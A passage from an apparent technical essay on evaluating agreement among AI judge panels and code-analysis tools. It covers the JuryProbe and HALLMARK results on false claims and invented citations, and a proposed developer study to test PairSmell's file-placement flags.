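This improvement comes from the sources. When the rule classifies a panel as risky, *JuryProbe* checks every accepted claim, which a simpler policy could do without the rule. The rule can save work only by identifying panels that don't need the check, and it has not yet done so reliably on natural data. It classified the panel as risky in 8 to 10 of 10 trials on each of three existing sets of claims. It cleared the panel in every trial only on a control set of claims that contradict themselves.

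The task was also easy once the judges had a source, because they only had to notice that a date or name didn't match. A harder test used 190 false scientific claims and the abstracts of published papers. Without the abstracts, 10 of the claims were accepted by all three judges, and with the abstracts none were. The judges' errors were still correlated, but the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.11.

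Three larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters compared with 7 to 12 billion in the original panel, still unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims. Checking the accepted claims against the abstracts reduced the majority's false acceptances from 44 to 2.

A panel that passes the test may not stay safe. When the researchers replaced the control claims with claims containing wrong numbers, a panel that the rule had cleared accepted 43 percent of the false ones. A new test on 95 false claims would have caught this change every time, but when claims with wrong names made up only 10 percent, it caught the change in just three of 10 trials. Engineers therefore have to keep labeling new items as long as they use the panel.

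### Another rater or different evidence?

An engineer who doubts a unanimous flag can ask another rater or look for another kind of evidence. In the running example with shared false alarms, the flag is right 33 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent requires multiplying the odds by about 39. A further check that confirms 80 percent of real flaws could do this if it confirmed no more than about 2 percent of false alarms. Another rater with the same blind spot would confirm nearly all of the false alarms.

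Access to outside sources does not necessarily make a tool's flags more trustworthy. In the *HALLMARK* tests, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, now an older model, access to databases of published papers. The share of invented citations it caught rose from 83.7 to 96.7 percent, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41.1 to 47.8 percent. With or without the databases, a flag roughly doubled the odds that a citation was invented. Its passes did become more trustworthy. A pass reduced those odds to about 28 percent of their original value without the databases and to about 6 percent with them.

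The extra false alarms occurred because the model tended to flag a citation as soon as one search found no match. Results were much better when a program compared each citation with the databases by fixed rules and GPT-5.1 judged only those the program couldn't settle. This method caught 97.4 percent of invented citations with a false-alarm rate of 3.9 percent, which makes a flag about 12 times as strong a sign of an invented citation as a flag from GPT-5.1 alone. The real advantage may be smaller, because the researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark.

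Poor sources may instead lead a panel to reject true claims. In one *JuryProbe* test, a simple search program retrieved one sentence for each scientific claim, and found relevant evidence for only 30 percent of the false ones. The panel still accepted only 1.6 percent of false claims, down from 21.1 percent. But the share of true claims it accepted also fell, from 59.5 to 29.5 percent, probably because the judges rejected claims that the retrieved sentence didn't support.

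Giving judges sources also doesn't prevent every kind of mistake. On the self-contradictory claims, giving the judges a source for every claim raised the share of false ones they accepted from 1.3 to 13.8 percent. They were checking whether each claim matched its source and could overlook that it contradicted itself.

For software and neural networks, the best new evidence often comes from running the program or retraining the network. If two tools identify a network's learning rate as the fault, a programmer can change the rate and retrain the network several times, as in the repair tests described earlier. If several models report a bug, an engineer can write a test that should fail if the bug is real. The test may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on another reading of the same code.

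### A study that would test PairSmell

A fifth tool that reads the same dependency graph would add little to PairSmell. It would be more useful to test whether developers agree with the flags, and whether they agree more often when more of the tools agree with each other. The researchers already have most of the data for this, because they ran all four tools on 20 projects.

For InSep, the study should start with pairs of files that have a direct dependency but sit in different folders. These fall into five groups, according to how many of the four tools join them, from zero to four. Sampling about nine pairs per group from each of the 11 Java projects would give about 99 pairs per group, enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Sampling evenly would also keep HBase and Mahout, which have more than half of the InSep flags, from dominating the result. No file should appear in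 more than one pair, so that one badly placed file counts only once.

Two developers from each project would then say, separately, whether the files in each pair belong in the same folder, and why. They would see pairs from all five groups in random order, without the tools' verdicts. At five minutes a pair, this would take about 80 hours in total. The possible results have quite different meanings:

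| Share of pairs that developers would put together | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Rises steadily from no tools to four | Agreement adds information beyond the dependency itself |
| Stays about the same | The dependency explains the flags, and the tools add little |
| Rises up to three tools, then falls | The tools share false alarms |

With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The same design works for InCol if the researchers use pairs in the same folder and count the tools that separate them. They should analyze helper folders and subfolders of one package separately, because Zhong and colleagues warn that both cause false alarms.

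The issue reports that Zhong and colleagues recommend would make a good second stage. If they were used as the first test, developers would know from the reports what answer the researchers expect, and there would be no unflagged pairs for comparison. It would also be hard to interpret a lack of reply from developers.

Planting misplaced files would take almost no work, because the tools don't use folders as input. Moving a well-placed file doesn't change their groupings if its dependencies stay the same. PairSmell gives the moved file a new InSep flag only if all four tools join it with a file it left behind. In the average project, all four tools join only 30 pairs that share a folder. Those pairs contain at most 60 files, or 8 percent of the average project's 746. Moving a file to the wrong folder would therefore produce no new InSep flag for at least 92 percent of files. Some of these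 files would get InCol flags with their new neighbors, and they could be counted from the existing data.

The projects' later history takes less effort to use but is less reliable. Liu and colleagues checked cases where a leading program reported that developers had moved a function between classes. Up to 43.8 percent were either not real moves or not corrections of Feature Envy. File moves probably have similar problems, so someone would have to read a sample of them before counting each one as a confirmed flaw.

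The study could also show which new evidence would improve PairSmell. In the follow-up, similarity of wording was among the strongest predictors of InCol flags. Researchers could divide the pairs that all four tools separate by whether their wording is similar, and compare how often developers agree with the flag in each group. They could do the same with co-change, which the follow-up left out because it is hard to collect while developers are working. If they also use co-change to judge the results, they should measure it over a different period for each use.
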